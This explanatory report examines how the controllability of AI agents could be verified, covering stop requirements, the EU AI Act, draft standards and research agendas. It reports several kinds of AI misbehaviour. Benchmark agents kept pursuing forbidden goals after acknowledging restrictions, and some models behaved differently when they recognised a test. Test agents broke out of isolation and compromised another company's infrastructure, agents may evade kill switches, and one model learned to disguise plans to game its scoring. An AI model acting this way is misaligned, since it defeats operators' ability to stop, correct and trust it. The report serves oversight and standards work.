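# Research agendas for making the controllability of AI systems verifiable

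## What would it mean to verify that an AI system can be controlled?

Verifying that an AI system can be controlled means producing evidence that the people responsible for it can limit what it does, redirect it, interrupt it and override its decisions while it runs. Legislators increasingly demand this ability. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) cites the EU AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to provide a "stop" button or a similar procedure. But regulators, buyers and even developers often have no accepted test for whether the most capable systems can be controlled in these ways. Several research agendas now describe the scientific problems that stand in the way of such tests, and researchers disagree about which of them can be solved soon.

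These systems are general-purpose, and people can adapt one model to a very wide range of tasks, from answering questions to writing software. AI agents are the hard case because they plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. An agent may create files, act on websites, spend money or delegate work to other agents, called sub-agents. Someone still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, whereas an agent may already have acted by the time anyone sees its mistake.

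### Control and controllability

Controllability is the degree to which authorised people can limit, redirect, interrupt and override a running AI system. They may have some of these abilities without the others. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The company could interrupt its service but could not limit it as the order required. That case concerned access to a model, but the same problem occurs with a single agent, which an operator may be able to shut down without being able to remove just one of its tools.

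Taking away a tool is an example of an autonomy limit, which restricts the tools, data, money, time or sub-agents an AI system may use without human approval. The most severe failure is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. This could happen passively, as people hand over more and more decisions, or actively, if a system undermines the measures meant to contain it. The failures that testers can study are smaller, such as when an agent keeps running for ten seconds after a stop command. That agent has failed a requirement but has not caused loss of control.

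In the older engineering sense, "control" is something people do to a running system. They monitor its behaviour and intervene when it strays, usually through a feedback loop like the one between a thermostat and a boiler. In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) instead define controllability as a property of the system itself. A controllable system yields to explicit runtime authority, so a signal to halt, change course or accept a restriction overrides its current task.

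The two definitions lead to different tests. A tester assesses control in the engineering sense by examining how well the apparatus around the system works, including how often the monitors catch bad behaviour and how fast the staff react. The tester assesses controllability in the sense of Li and colleagues by sending the signal and checking whether the system yields. Good results on one test can hide problems with the other, because an excellent monitor is of little use if the agent carries on after the alarm, and always yielding doesn't make an agent safer if nobody is watching it.

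Li and colleagues list five properties that a controllable system should have. Higher-priority signals must prevail (authority), and a stop must take effect in time, including on alternative routes and delegated work (interruptibility). Control must be enforced during deployment, not just shape training (runtime enforceability). It must also survive long tasks and hostile inputs (persistence) and leave records that others can inspect (auditability). They present this as a design target, not as something anyone has built. Their definition also requires the system to keep its ordinary usefulness when no control signal is present, since otherwise an agent that refused all work would count as perfectly controllable.

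Li and colleagues distinguish controllability from alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. Alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability concerns what happens when the default is not good enough. They draw this distinction in reply to the objection that an agent which ignores a stop signal is simply badly aligned, so better training would solve both problems. The distinction is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on where the stop mechanism sits. If the stop signal reaches the model as another message, yielding to it is a trained behaviour like any other, and the objection has some force. An operator who can cut off the agent's computing process and revoke its passwords from outside can stop it regardless of how the model was trained.

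*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) also includes people in its definition of controllability, which requires operators who understand the situation, an interface they can use and the authority to make the final decision. This much broader standard is harder to test because the result depends on staffing and training as well as on software. The narrower definition is more practical for a machine-level test, provided that somebody checks the human requirements separately.

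### Specification, validation and verification

Suppose a bank wants an agent to handle payments to its suppliers, and the contract requires that "an authorised operator can halt this agent within five seconds, whatever task it is doing". Systems engineers would call this a specification, a precise statement of how a system should behave, though this one is less precise than it looks. Verification means giving evidence or proof that the system meets the specification. Validation means checking that the specification, and the system built to it, meet the real need. Assurance is the whole process of establishing that a system performs as intended, including specification, design, verification and validation.

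A system can pass verification and still fail validation. The bank's agent might halt in four seconds every time, but leave half a batch of payments sent and the other half missing from the ledger. The EU AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state", but Perez observes that legal instruments rarely specify what a safe state is. People may also fail to use a stop button that works, and testing the button would not reveal this. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and became caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

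For ordinary machines, regulators can often base validation on injury records. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* (2015), a US federal rule from 1979, is based on an estimate of 77,000 blade-contact injuries a year. The Commission expected the rule's shields and blade controls together to prevent about 60,000 of them or make them less severe.

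The evidence for AI is thinner. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agents. The proportions are rough because they rely on language models to judge whether a stop that did not happen would have been possible. Still, they suggest that a technical requirement like the bank's targets a real deficiency in the case of agents.

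### Two things called verification

Writers on AI policy also use "verification" to mean finding out whether a developer or a state has kept a promise. For example, a government that has agreed to limit the computing power used for training may have to show other governments that it has done so. One proposed tool is attestation, a signed statement, often produced by trusted hardware, about what software ran, where and how much. Calling this activity "checking compliance" is clearer, and leaves "verification" to mean establishing whether a system meets its specification.

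The answers to the two questions are independent. A developer may install the stop mechanism it promised, but the mechanism may not work. Or the mechanism may work in the laboratory, but the developer may leave it out of the version customers use.

The difference hardly matters for lawn mowers. Manufacturers and importers must certify that their mowers meet the standard, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Power Lawn Mowers Walk Behind*, and the Commission has its own manual for compliance testing. An engineer who times how long a production mower's blade takes to stop learns both whether the design works and whether the manufacturer's certificate is true of that machine. The bank's agent, however, probably runs on the developer's servers, so a tester could see it halt correctly on Monday and not be able to tell which version the bank was using on Tuesday.

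### Five conditions for a testable requirement

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's mower rule contains almost the same requirement as the bank's contract. The blade must come to a complete stop within 3.0 seconds after the operator releases the control. The mower must run at maximum speed for at least six minutes immediately before the test, and the blade must be at maximum speed when the operator releases the control. Testers may use any method that measures the interval.

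Setting that rule beside the five-second halt brings out five things that a requirement needs before anyone can test it. The list is this reference's own analytic device and does not come from a law or a standard:

1. a precisely stated property;
2. a threshold;
3. a test whose result predicts behaviour in use;
4. a tester with enough access;
5. evidence that stays valid when the system changes.

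The mower rule specifies exactly what must stop, which is the blade's motion in its normal direction of travel. On some mowers the engine must keep running. "Halt this agent" is less specific. It could mean that the model stops producing text, that the software around it stops sending commands to other programs, or that its effects in the world cease. These may happen at very different times. For example, an agent can start a long job on a rented server, assign work to three sub-agents, and then halt on command while the job and the sub-agents continue.

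Perez's series of stops begins with an escalator, moves to a process plant that operators must shut down in sequence and a railway where one stop affects other trains, and ends with agentic AI. In agentic AI, control is divided among many actors, and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. A tighter version of the bank's requirement would measure the time from the operator's command to the last action by the agent or anything it had set in motion. It would also name the operators authorized to give the command.

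A three-second stopping limit is a meaningful threshold for a mower, but a five-second limit for an AI agent means little unless we know how much the agent can do in that time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale as a practical obstacle to oversight. An agent that issues twenty commands a second could issue a hundred and still halt within the five-second limit.

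No finite number of trials can establish that a system will halt "whatever task it is doing", but trials can support a claim about its failure rate. If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one halt in a thousand fails, a tester needs (0.999)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the conclusion covers only the kinds of task the tester sampled. The contract therefore needs to specify a time, a tolerable failure rate and the tasks to which they apply.

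Trained models differ most from machines in how well a test result predicts behaviour in use. The mower's designers know what makes a blade hard to stop, so the rule can prescribe a demanding case, a warm machine at full speed, and the same physics applies in the laboratory and on the lawn. A general-purpose model's behaviour emerges from training, so engineers cannot tell from the design which task, tool or instruction will make the agent hardest to interrupt. In the benchmark that Li and colleagues built, agents often acknowledged a restriction and then kept working towards the forbidden goal. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result.

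A stop mechanism outside the model removes part of this difficulty. Ending a computing process is ordinary software engineering, and a tester can time it much as the Commission times a blade. But the agent may find a way around the switch. Perez regards that possibility as the real novelty of agentic AI, since a sufficiently capable system can act strategically against interruption. Some of what the agent did before it was stopped may also be impossible to undo. *Regulating AI Agents* accordingly expresses doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will be effective for agents that work in novel scenarios or take irreversible actions.

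The engineer testing the mower can inspect any part that seems relevant, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission manual specifies the procedures, equipment, order of tests and report format. Access is harder to get when a tester needs to confirm that the bank's agent has halted. This requires records of every command the agent sent and every sub-agent it started, and some of those records belong to cloud companies or the owners of other websites.

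An incident in July 2026 shows how partial access limits verification. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could see that the activity on its own systems had ended, but it could not have verified from those systems that the agents had halted.

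Test results also go out of date. A mower's brake may wear after it leaves the factory, but the mower does not suddenly gain new functions, and when manufacturers introduce an unfamiliar design, the Commission's manual provides for amending the test procedures. The bank's agent may change every week as the developer updates the model, the bank connects the agent to another payment system, someone rewrites its standing instructions, and it accumulates memory across sessions. Any of these changes could affect what the agent has running when the stop command arrives. Repeating 3,000 trials after every change would be slow and expensive, so the bank and the developer would have to agree in advance which changes invalidate the old result and have some reason to believe that the others are harmless.

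## What do laws and standards already require, and which tests are missing?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button. The high-risk category is defined by law and includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must also design them so that human overseers can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, and disregard or reverse their output.

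Article 14 applies to a system based on its purpose, not its capability. It covers an agent that decides on a bank's loan applications but probably not one that pays the bank's suppliers, even if both run on the same model.

The consolidated wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page contains no time limit, failure rate or test method. Its only number applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector can check the rule by counting the people who confirmed a match, but that doesn't measure how often two people confirm a wrong one.

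### Process and performance requirements

A process requirement obliges an organisation to have or do something, such as keep a procedure for stopping the system, train the overseers or document the risks. A performance requirement sets a result the system must achieve, such as stopping within five seconds in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts. An auditor can check a process requirement by reading documents and looking at the product, but checking a performance requirement involves running the system and measuring it.

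Article 14's clause on stopping requires the provider to supply a stop button and also requires a result, that the system halts in a safe state. But without a threshold for that result, an auditor can check little except that the button exists. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, turn the article into sample checklist items, one of which is that the overseer has a stop button to intervene with. A provider could satisfy that item with a button that takes two minutes to work or leaves three sub-agents running.

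The clause on automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, has the same weakness. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. On a checklist, this becomes a record that someone told them about it. Langer and colleagues describe a possible test in which overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs, stepped in when they should have and corrected the decisions accurately.

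Such studies are expensive because they need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a reliable conclusion often takes several studies. A result from a hiring office may not hold in a hospital, and nobody has settled whether to repeat the study after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any implementation could pass as compliant.

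Article 14 has no performance requirement like the mower rule's three-second limit. A hiring tool and a system that runs part of a power grid need very different stopping times, so legislators could not sensibly have set one limit for both. The article requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, explains that the Act lays down essential requirements and that technical standards define how to meet them in practice. EU product law generally works this way. Any time limit and test would therefore have to come from the people writing the standards.

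### How a European standard is made

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, to write standards on ten aspects of AI, including human oversight, according to The European Files. The work went to JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI which they had set up in June 2021, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

A working group then writes a draft and sends it to national experts. According to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), on 12 November 2024 experts received a working draft of the framework that was to cover oversight, and they had four weeks to comment. A more mature draft goes to enquiry, where national members and other interested parties comment on it and the members say whether they approve it. Ordinarily a formal vote follows. Once the standard passes,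 the national bodies adopt it as their own.

A standard gains legal weight once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard has met the corresponding duty in the Act, which is called a presumption of conformity. Providers may ignore the standard, but they then have to show compliance some other way. If the oversight standard consists of process requirements, a provider could earn the presumption without anyone having measured how long its system takes to stop.

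### The draft European standard on human oversight

Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft standard prEN 18229-3 for comment as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its table of contents follows Article 14 closely, with a separate heading for each thing an overseer must be able to do: "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". It also includes the heading "Reaction timeframe", so the drafters have at least recognised that timing matters.

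That heading comes under risk-management integration, next to the identification of risk scenarios, which suggests that each provider is meant to derive a reaction time from its own analysis of what could go wrong. A single limit in seconds would be surprising anyway, because DIN says the draft covers every sector. Letting providers choose the time could still produce a performance requirement if they also have to measure whether their systems meet it.

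Only one heading in the contents includes the word "testing". It concerns automation bias, which Langer and colleagues had singled out as hard to turn into a standard. That clause is less than a page long, which leaves little room for a study design. The clause on reaching a safe state is also shorter than a page. The drafters go into most detail on biometric identification, the one duty for which the law already contained a number. It gets about three pages, with separate headings for the review process, the independence of reviewers and their competence.

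Another heading, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", shows that the drafters expect some systems to act too fast for anyone to step in. For these systems, a stop button may matter less than limits on what they can do before someone presses it.

### An international specification for controllability

The closest thing to an engineering standard for AI controllability is ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, issued it as a Technical Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard, and describe it as primarily guidance.

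To be controllable under ISO/IEC TS 8200, a system must be able to show its current state to a controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions by moving from one state to another. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and every uncertain state counts as unsafe. A system is out of control when it is in an unsafe state and cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions, whether because of a broken connection, a defect, a shortage of resources or a security problem.

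These definitions come with the outline of a test. Designers should choose states that matter to the system's job, last long enough to test, show up in logs or similar tools, and can be reached through defined operations. An engineer can then put the system into each state, send an instruction and check which state it ends up in. For the bank's agent, the states might be "idle", "preparing a batch" and "sending a batch". ISO/IEC also define an atomic operation as one that a system performs either completely or not at all. The bank would want sending a batch of payments to be atomic, since somebody might interrupt it halfway.

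This works for a machine whose designers can list its states, but an agent built on a language model chooses its steps as it goes. When asked to chase a missing invoice, it might write a short program, open a supplier's website or hand the job to a sub-agent, and no designer will have listed all the resulting combinations. If the rule that uncertain states are unsafe were applied literally, such an agent would count as unsafe for much of the time it runs. That may be right for a nuclear plant, but few companies would accept it for office software.

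The specification has clauses on functional and non-functional testing and a sample form for recording results. Ideally, the system should hand control to a person within "reasonable" limits of time, space, energy and complexity. The specification sets no general time limit, so whoever applies it has to decide what is reasonable.

ISO and IEC are also preparing *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). Public comment closed in February 2026, and in July a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed it as unfinished. The document is titled as guidance, so it is unlikely to set a pass mark either.

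### Official frameworks for general-purpose models and agents

The EU deals with general-purpose models outside Article 14. Under the voluntary Code of Practice the Commission published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models agree to assess four systemic risks, including loss of control. Each developer must set a threshold for how much of that risk is acceptable, but this is a process requirement because the developer chooses the level.

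In the United States the work is voluntary and at an earlier stage. In February, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from the standards agency NIST, introduced a programme run by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST plans to support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols through which agents can work together, and fund research on security and agent identity. Its early consultations concerned agent security and how to identify agents and authorise their actions. These subjects bear on autonomy limits because an operator can hardly restrict an agent that other systems cannot recognise. But NIST's outline contains no requirement to stop an agent and no test of whether one stops.

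China and Singapore have been more specific about agents. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, compares the two countries' frameworks with Article 14. Version 2.0 of the AI safety governance framework from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous operations. Makers of electrical circuit breakers specify and test the current that trips them. The Chinese framework, as the Consensus describes it, gives no equivalent figure for how much unusual behaviour should trip a breaker, or how fast.

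Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, asks organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent must wait for human approval. The triggers are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries that users set. IMDA also applied its framework to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and recommended that kill switches run on separate infrastructure that the agent cannot tamper with. This design recommendation is easier to check than most requirements, because an engineer can find out whether the agent's account has permission to alter the switch. It is harder to establish whether a capable agent could get round the switch, which is a question for technical work on stopping agents.

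### The missing tests

Most of these texts require a capability or a procedure. The table lists some of these requirements, along with what one would need to measure to turn each into a performance requirement. The right-hand column is this report's own interpretation.

| Demand | What a test would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Halt in a safe state (Article 14) | Time from the command to the last action by the agent or anything it started, and the share of halts that leave work half done |
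| Overseers remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Share of planted errors that overseers catch in realistic working conditions |
| Hand over control within reasonable limits (TS 8200) | Time a person needs to understand the situation and take a correct action |
| Circuit breakers and one-click control (TC260) | How often the breaker trips when it should and when it should not, and how often one command reaches every sub-agent |
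| Human approval before irreversible actions (Singapore) | Share of irreversible actions that the agent submits for approval, including kinds that nobody listed beforehand |
| Kill switch that the agent cannot tamper with (Singapore) | Success rate of determined attempts to disable or avoid the switch |

Engineers could start on parts of this list now, such as timing a halt, which requires a clock and good records. The fifth row is much harder to test because a tester first has to know which of an agent's actions are irreversible, and that can depend on facts outside the system. For example, an email to a colleague does little harm if the agent corrects it a minute later, but the same email to a journalist may be impossible to take back.

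### Why the standards are late

The EU had planned to apply its high-risk rules from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which Annex I covers. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

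Postponing the dates was a political decision, but slow progress on the standards helped lead to it. Before the change, the law firm CMS reported that delays in the standards had prompted suggestions to postpone parts of the Act. The reasons for those delays therefore need explaining.

Most of the evidence points to procedure as the cause of the delay in the AI Act's standards. When CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) appeared in October of that year, the quality-management standard had not reached enquiry, almost two and a half years after the Commission's request. Missing science is unlikely to explain this, because committees had decades of experience with quality management before AI agents became a concern. The draft on risk management, another established field, went to enquiry only in May 2026, as the cover of CEN-CENELEC's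 *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows.

The draft on logging, or how a system records its operation, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the 12 February 2025 deadline given in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). This case is less clear-cut, because logging was once part of a broader trustworthiness framework, and difficulties with the other parts may have delayed it. The committee later divided the framework. In March 2026 Serbia's standards body, ISS, registered a project, *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), that covered both transparency and human oversight. By July transparency had its own part, and the separate oversight draft then reached public comment in Germany only about ten weeks after logging had gone to enquiry.

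CEN and CENELEC also treated the problem as procedural. In October 2025 they decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if its enquiry went well, and called the measure exceptional and temporary. A smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts. According to CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their objection matters because much of a standard's authority comes from how many parties have agreed to it.

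Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the quality-management standard as adopted under the faster procedure on 12 July 2026, with effect from 14 October. The adoption came less than nine months after CEN and CENELEC announced that procedure. This process standard covers how a provider organises its work. The public enquiry on the draft oversight standard ran from August until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. If that draft moves at a similar pace, it could be ready by mid-2027, some months before Article 14 begins to apply. Meanwhile, AESIA, Spain's AI agency, has published its own guideline on Article 14.

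In the United States, politics explains the absence of a binding requirement better than a lack of research does. NIST describes an industry-led effort with voluntary guidelines, and lists American dominance in the technology as one of its aims. A government that wanted a mandatory stopping time could set one for simple cases without waiting for any research.

Missing science has affected the content of the standards more than their timing. A committee that doesn't know how to measure effective oversight can still publish on schedule by requiring a procedure instead. ISO and IEC did something like this in 2024, when they issued TS 8200 with clauses on testing but left "reasonable" for others to define. Langer and colleagues give the best evidence that effective oversight is hard to measure and that more meetings would not solve the problem. They argue that some duties have no clear ground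 truth. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Other duties depend on states of mind, such as whether an overseer understands a system's limits.

The faster procedure also makes such gaps harder to fill. When CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they defer comments from the enquiry to the standard's next version. If they skip the vote on the oversight draft, a national expert who asked for a proper stopping test in September 2026 would have to wait for the second edition.

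## Which open problems do the research agendas treat as blocking?

None of the main research agendas lists the research problems that must be solved before a proper stopping test can be written into the second edition of the European standard. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) come closest with a remark in the second International AI Safety Report. They write that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, which makes it harder to design oversight measures and standards for safety testing.

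A problem is blocking if someone must solve it before a standard can pair a requirement with a test that supports it. Judging by the wording of the agendas, most of the blocking problems arise because test results don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Outside testers also need secure access to the systems, but the agendas describe known methods for providing it that developers haven't fully implemented.

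### Who wrote the agendas

The International AI Safety Report originated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where world leaders asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and a team of more than 30 people writes it. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, along with companies and civil society groups, comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what to include. The published list of nominating governments includes China, India and the UK, but not the United States, where developers produced almost two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024.

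The International AI Safety Report 2026 appeared in February and covers evidence published before December 2025. It identifies evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers, but it doesn't recommend policies or rank the problems it describes, so readers don't learn which gap to close first. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, intending the report to complement assessments of broader concerns such as human rights, including those of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

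The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) combines proposals from the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen other research frameworks. Its organisers want to steer research. A planning committee of eight wrote a draft, which more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed in Singapore on 26 April 2025 and commented on over several rounds.

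*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the second edition, came out in July 2026. More than 100 participants from 13 countries had met for two days in May to discuss it. Casper and Mindermann present it as a complement to the International AI Safety Report that focuses on what researchers should do next. They say it is not a policy document, though one of its notes translates the research into policy areas.

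Contributors to the 2026 edition include employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as staff of government safety institutes, all speaking for themselves and not for their employers. So many people commented on the text that it probably lost some of its more contested claims. Its blunter statements are more credible because researchers at the companies concerned had a chance to object to them. Omissions are harder to interpret, since a topic may be missing because nobody thought it important or because participants could not agree on it.

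When the International AI Safety Report and the Consensus both describe a problem as unsolved, that is closer to one opinion than to two independent ones. Bengio chairs the Report and sits on the steering committee of the Consensus. Sören Mindermann was a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus after advising Bengio on the Report, and Stephen Casper wrote for both. The Consensus also draws on the Report, and the 2026 Report cites the 2025 Consensus as an outline of research priorities.

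Two other sources are narrower. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and their co-authors, catalogues technical questions that bear on governance. Reuel's work was among the frameworks the 2025 Consensus drew on. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings mainly between Chinese and Western scientists, produce short joint statements. These are calls for action and don't review the state of each method, so they are of little use for a problem-by-problem comparison.

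### How to tell which problems are blocking

Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus gives its research problems a numbered ranking. Casper and Mindermann report a high level of agreement on priorities, but also say that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research. Participants may have agreed on what belonged on the list but disagreed about the order. The policy note in the 2026 edition lists the most urgent research in seven areas, from cyber misuse to loss of control, but doesn't rank the areas or the items within them.

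Readers therefore have to infer from the wording which problems are blocking. The useful signs are statements that current methods cannot do something, that a field is immature, or that progress is critical within months. But strong wording may describe a problem that doesn't have to be solved to test controllability. The bluntest phrase in the 2026 edition, "fundamentally unsolvable", refers to disagreement among people about how AI systems should behave. The bank in the earlier example can ask for an agent that halts within five seconds without settling that disagreement.

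A problem can also be urgent without being blocking. Casper and Mindermann consider it crucial to manage AI-enabled cyberattacks in the coming months, and they may well be right, but no test of whether an AI system can be stopped depends on that work. So a problem should count as blocking only if an agenda describes it in strong terms and at least one of the five conditions for a testable requirement depends on it.

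This rule has an obvious weakness because writers reuse sentences. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues wrote that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that sentence appears word for word in 2026. The statement that strong assurance about frontier systems is "not possible" with current methods also stayed the same from 2025 to 2026. Researchers may have made too little progress to justify a revision, or nobody may have reread the sentences.

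There is some reason to believe the first explanation, because the writers revised other passages where something had changed. They described the science of evaluating what models can do and tend to do as "nascent" in 2025 and "not fully mature" in 2026. They also added that frontier models now make fewer accidental false statements, and that developers have made their safeguards much more laborious to get round. If the writers were paying attention when they revised those passages, the sentences they left unchanged are some evidence for the first explanation, though weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

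The two editions are also hard to compare because their formats differ. The 2026 edition opens most topics with short notes on updates, advantages and challenges, which the 2025 edition lacks. Some problems may look more serious in 2026 only because the new format includes a place to list challenges. Surveys that ask experts for numerical ratings avoid some of these difficulties, but they have others, and they are more relevant to the question of why researchers disagree.

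### Eight problems compared

The table gives the statement in each text that comes closest to describing the problem. The last column shows which of the five conditions the problem affects: (1) a precisely stated property, (2) a threshold, (3) a test whose result predicts behaviour in use, (4) a tester with enough access, and (5) evidence that stays valid when the system changes. That column is an interpretation and does not come from the agendas.

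| Open problem | Tegmark and colleagues, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Casper and Mindermann, July 2026 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test validity | Measurements generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision | Tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world | Evaluation is an "immature field", and models that recognise tests have distorted some results | 3, 5 |
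| Risk thresholds | Researchers still have to develop technical "red lines" | Developers' safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds | Practical thresholds are still to come, and better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical within months | 2 |
| Worst-case estimates | Tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour | Finding no risk does not mean that the risk is low | High-confidence estimates are beyond established methods | 3 |
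| Reliable monitoring | Monitors need to become both more effective and more efficient | Safeguards do not reliably prevent harm in all contexts | Monitors are nearly universal, but imperfect and open to attack | 3, 5 |
| Trustworthy AI overseers | Oversight by weaker systems might not scale to superhuman ones | Researchers cannot reliably explain why a model gives a particular output | Nobody has verified that the overseers are themselves aligned | 3, 4 |
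| Quantitative guarantees | Strong assurance is "not possible" with current methods | Robust, quantifiable assurances do not yet exist | Strong assurance is "not possible" with current methods | 1, 3 |
| Secure access for outsiders | Feasible, but the right level of access is unsettled | Standardised external audits of developers' frameworks do not exist | Feasible, but practice lags behind what is possible | 4 |
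| Multi-agent behaviour | Failures are hard to demonstrate in the laboratory | A fault in one model can spread to every application built on it | Failures are hard to demonstrate, and developers do not train agents for strategic encounters | 1, 3, 5 |

The entries differ in how strongly they support calling a problem blocking. For quantitative guarantees, all three texts state that researchers cannot yet do what a standard would need. For secure access, however, both editions of the Consensus state that methods for building the infrastructure are known to be possible. The entries from Bengio and colleagues on AI overseers and multi-agent behaviour are only indirectly relevant. The first concerns unexplained outputs, which are a problem in any model, including one that supervises others. The second concerns a fault shared by many applications, which is different from agents interacting badly.

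### Why most of the problems concern prediction

Six of the eight problems affect the third condition, that a test result should predict behaviour in use. Tegmark and colleagues name three kinds of validity that existing measurements often lack, and a test of the bank's five-second halt could lack any of them. It would lack internal validity if the score reflected the test rather than the agent, for example because the test software cut the agent off after five seconds anyway. It would lack external validity if the agent halted in the test environment but not at the bank, where it has more tools and a longer memory. It would lack construct validity if the tester timed the wrong thing, such as when the model stops producing text instead of when the payments stop.

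Evaluation awareness makes these problems worse, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Casper and Mindermann suggest removing cues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour while it runs. They also want evaluators to record the version of the system, its environment, the task, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the result to a risk. This record would help the bank work out whether an earlier result still applied to the system it was now running, although it would not make the test more predictive.

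Worst-case estimates suffer from a simple asymmetry. Let h(x) be the harm a system does in situation x, let X be all the situations it could meet, and let S be the ones that testers try. Since S is part of X,

max h(x) over S ≤ max h(x) over X.

The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. The roughly 3,000 clean halts from the earlier calculation don't rule out worse behaviour, because an attacker would search for the one task that keeps the agent running.

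Casper and Mindermann mention several ways to find worse behaviour in testing. Evaluators can use a version of the model without its trained refusals, give it tools, or make small changes to its weights, the numbers set during training. Each method may raise the lower bound on how bad the model's behaviour can get, but none gives an upper bound.

A quantitative guarantee would supply the upper bound, ideally as a stated limit on how likely a behaviour is. The agendas compare this to the assurances for jet engines and nuclear reactors. The methods include formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues described such a proof as a 100 percent guarantee, given specified assumptions. However, proving that an agent halts first requires an exact definition of halting, so this problem also affects the first condition.

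In both editions, "not possible" refers to strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. Both also mention narrower proofs, about the software around a model and the measures that contain it. Neither edition claims that nobody can prove anything useful about controllability.

If testers cannot predict what a system will do, operators can still watch what it does. Good monitoring would also help with the fifth condition, because it covers the current version of a system rather than one tested last month. According to Casper and Mindermann, monitoring is simple to set up and almost every frontier system has some form of it, though not all of it is rigorous. Monitoring a system that tries to evade it remains an open problem. Developers can also damage a monitor by using its output as a training signal. Tegmark and colleagues describe a model that planned to exploit the scoring of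 its programming work. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them.

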